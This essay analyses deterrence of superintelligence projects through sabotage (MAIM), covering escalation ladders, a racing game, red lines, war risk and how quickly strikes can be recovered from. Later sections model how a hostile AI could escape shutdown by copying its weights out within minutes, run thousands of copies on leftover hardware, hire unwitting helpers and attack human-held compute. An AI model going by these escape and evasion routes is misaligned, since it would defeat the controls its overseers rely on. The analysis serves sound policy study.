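The argument for deterrence starts with a country close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If the country loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate every other country. Its rivals lose either way, so they have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A government that expects rivals to do this won't attempt the project, or will agree to inspections first.

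Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the world, because AI projects are much easier to disrupt than to defend. Their ladder of escalation starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They mention air and missile strikes but add that "kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary", since cheaper and quieter methods should work.

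They also doubt that a country could escape the threat by building underground. They estimate that burying the largest data centers would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The Russian estimate of 30–40% extra was for much smaller sites. Disloyal employees and hackers could still harm a buried project, and rivals could interfere during the years of construction.

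The proposal includes measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would explain in advance what they would respond to and how. They would build their data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These inspectors might be AI systems that could report on a site without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to buy time for an agreement and don't expect it to last for decades.

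A simple game shows what such a threat could change. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the game to explain a view the paper rejects, that countries should race to build AGI. AGI here means an AI at least as good as the most competent people in every mental field. If neither of two countries races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

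If successful sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing, and it has more than a 25% chance of working, racing alone is worth less than 3 points on average. A country whose rival holds back should then hold back too, so the threat can deter racing even if the sabotage would probably fail. But it gives two countries that are already racing no reason to stop, because the one that stops still gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the 25% is an illustration.

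### Could rivals agree on a red line?

Under MAIM, states threaten a rival's project before it has produced anything, when they may not know how far along it is, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that nobody could miss. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between the two in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clear trigger, set early enough for rivals to act on it.

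The difficulty is partly technical. The same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and train a new model at night, as Yandex's do, so a satellite image of a busy data center reveals very little about whether it is training a model. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on inspections and espionage to find out. A defender of MAIM could reply that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades, and that vagueness may make governments more cautious.

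Barnett and Scher (2025), also writing for MIRI, say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence would require AI projects to have security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what was going on and interfere. That level of security would be hard to set and maintain. A company that improves its defenses against thieves may also unintentionally weaken the deterrent. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold now, while leading models need many thousands of chips, but could stop holding later.

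### Would an attack start a war?

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage, the same as in an American race for dominance. They rate it as medium if things continue as they are, and low under a negotiated halt. But they expect sabotage to reduce the risk of losing control of AI from high to medium, because it would slow development. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favor a halt.

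Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to AGI. They think such a war is especially likely when a country can't convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Even so, they see a possible role for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation.

Supporters of MAIM reply that the lower steps of the escalation ladder exist so that nobody has to bomb anything, and that covert sabotage lets a government pretend nothing happened. This is reasonable, but the deniability also weakens the deterrent.

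The strikes of 2026 show how quickly victims can retaliate in kind, as Ukraine did within weeks of the campaign against Kyiv. But they took place in wars that had already begun, so they don't settle the question. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a similar cycle in a model of competition between countries, where each builds up its own AI resources and tries to degrade its rival's. It cites Iran's drone attacks as an example. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it can explain how an arms race might develop but not how likely one is.

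MAIM is also less mutual than its name suggests. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so China would have to destroy far more to reduce US compute to any given level, and would have more trouble replacing its own losses. The weaker side might feel pressure to strike early, while that could still make a difference.

### Dispersal, rebuilding and better algorithms

A government that fears an attack can spread its computing power over many sites, and developers have already trained large models across multiple sites. This makes a project harder to stop with a few strikes, but it makes espionage and cyberattacks only somewhat harder because the sites still share staff, software and networks. That may be why Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on espionage and cyberattacks.

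A more serious problem with physical attacks is that the target can rebuild. An attacker who destroyed 30% of a rival's compute might gain four and a half months. Repeated raids could prolong the delay, as they did at the German oil plants, but each would risk war. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that a few months might be enough to negotiate, and that if the threat works, nobody has to attack. Still, a government that expected to recover within half a year might risk being attacked.

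Striking chip plants as well would lengthen the delay from months to years, but it would also hurt the attacker. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in the chip supply, and the United States depends on Taiwan for almost all its AI processors. Neither country has much reason to destroy those plants except in a war it thinks it is losing, or to stop something it fears more.

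Better algorithms can make up for lost chips. A team from Epoch AI and MIT estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months, with a range of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer that lost 30% of its chips could train an equally good model on the rest about four months later, even if it bought no more chips. If its stock of chips also grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, the delay would be about two months.

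Strikes would probably slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments, and a developer short of chips could run fewer. But rivals and universities would also be making discoveries, and many of those would become public. Destroying a developer would not remove the abilities of models that were already published, and others could build on those models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best model that anyone can download is only 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

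### What a hostile AI would need from people

People worried about a hostile AI have some reason for optimism, because an AI depends on people to make its chips, maintain its buildings and supply its electricity. If its owners still control the building, they can shut off the power without destroying anything. If only the grid supply were cut, backup generators would keep the AI running until their fuel ran out, typically within a few days, unless someone delivered more. A strike would be necessary only if people had lost control of the site, or if whoever controlled it refused to act.

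A halt to repairs would take effect more slowly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, and that faulty accelerators caused 148 of them. If each of those 148 faults had permanently disabled an accelerator, Meta would have been losing about 6% of its accelerators a year. At that rate, a hostile AI with electricity but no repair crews could still have about half its accelerators after ten years. Pumps, fans and power equipment would probably fail much sooner and shut down whole rooms of accelerators, but people couldn't count on that happening within days or weeks.

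A hostile AI might also get help. It could hire technicians who didn't know who was paying them, or a country might protect it because its government believed the AI was still under control. In the second case, a strike on the AI's data center would be an attack on that country.

### Why copies make strikes less effective

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that can be sent elsewhere. The 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second. Google's engineers took three and a half hours to switch off one overheating building in London, even though they had full control of the site and nobody disputed who was in charge. A government deciding whether to bomb a data center would almost certainly take longer. If it waited for proof that the AI was hostile, the order could easily come after the weights had been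 copied elsewhere.

Running the stolen or escaped copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the whole model, and about as much computing power as 20 H100s. Even if strikes destroyed 99% of the world's AI compute, the remaining 1% would equal about 171,000 H100s, which in servers like that one could run more than 8,000 copies at once.

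Smaller models need even less hardware. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well on several tests as Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the OLMo model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. An AI dangerous enough to justify air strikes might well be much larger, though. Even if strikes couldn't get rid of a hostile AI, they could still limit what it could do, since a few thousand copies may be far less dangerous than millions.

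An unknown number of other machines could also run a model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI accelerators from the five largest designers, so it leaves out gaming computers and ordinary servers, which are slower but very common.

If the United States shut down every AI chip in the country, roughly 28% of the world's AI compute would remain elsewhere, equivalent to almost 5 million H100s based on Stanford HAI's global total. Other governments would have to shut down their chips at the same time, and some might suspect a trick to weaken them. They would also be strongly tempted to hold out, since any country that did would have most of the world's working AI.

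Strikes would also cut off services people depend on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies and among the largest owners of AI chips, so bombing their data centers would take down banks, shops and hospital records along with the AI. A controlled shutdown could be more selective, since an owner can often cut power to the halls with AI accelerators and leave the rest running. But the longer people wait and the more work they hand over to AI, the more disruptive even a selective shutdown would be.

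### Acting before an AI has spread

All this favors acting early. The most famous argument for doing so is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a March 2023 essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. Governments would track every AI chip sold and be willing to use air strikes to destroy data centers that broke the ban. He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

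Yudkowsky was describing how states would enforce an international agreement, as they might enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. Many readers took this as a call for violence against AI companies, but he has said he opposes attacks by individuals. His proposal also avoids the problem of copies. It targets sites that are still training a model, so there might be nothing dangerous to copy yet, and a large training run needs many chips in a few places.

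Another weakness is that a country that refused to sign might have nuclear weapons, and a strike on it could kill millions of people to prevent a disaster that many experts consider unlikely. The limit on compute would also have to keep falling. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every eight months, it would drop to an eighth in two years, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Whether the strikes are worth it depends mostly on how likely one thinks the disaster is, and Yudkowsky thinks it is nearly certain without a ban.

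Barnett and Scher prefer a plan that aims at the same result with less reliance on force. They want governments to build an "off switch" before anyone has decided to use it. This would consist of the legal and technical means to find the world's AI chips and stop dangerous work on them. With a working off switch, owners and inspectors could do most of what would otherwise require air strikes, and do it everywhere at about the same time.

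### Options once an AI has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer, considers what governments could do if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. It examines three global measures: shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over huge areas, and releasing other AI systems designed to hunt the hostile one or crowd it out of the computers it is using.

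Vermeer concluded that none of these three options could be relied on. Nobody can turn off the internet from one place, because thousands of separate networks run it. An electromagnetic pulse would do enormous harm to people, and some computers would probably survive it. An AI built to hunt down the hostile one doesn't exist yet and might itself become hard to control. He recommended that governments plan and coordinate in advance.

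The study briefly analyzes options without testing them, and it starts from close to the worst case. A hostile AI confined to one company's data centers would be much easier to stop. But the fact that the study considers nuclear explosions at all suggests how hard it would be to stop an AI once copies are everywhere. Strikes on individual buildings would then help only people who already knew where nearly all the copies were.

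### If the AI's side attacks first

A hostile AI, or people helping it, might instead attack computers that people still control. The most likely reason would be to weaken the AI systems people use to detect and fight it. It might also want to stop people from training better systems.

Physical attacks would be a slow way for a hostile AI to gain the upper hand. Suppose it ran on 5% of the world's compute and people held the other 95%. If it destroyed half of theirs, its share of what remained would rise only to about 9.5%. To reach half, it would have to destroy almost 95% of theirs while losing none of its own. Taking over machines would work better, because each one it captured would add to its compute as well as reduce theirs, and an AI able to do that would have little reason to start with physical attacks.

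Open attacks would also reveal the AI while it still depended on people for power and spare parts. If people still held the chip plants and production was unaffected, they would need about five months to recover from losing half their compute, while the AI would struggle to buy chips openly.

Attacks on chip plants would remove that advantage. Both sides would then be limited to the chips they already had, and the AI might be willing to wait if it had a safe supply of electricity. But unless it could build its own plants, it would eventually need new chips, so destroying the existing plants would hurt it too.

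People could be more vulnerable than a hostile AI in one respect, because they need hospitals, payments and communications to keep working, while the AI needs only enough machines to run on.
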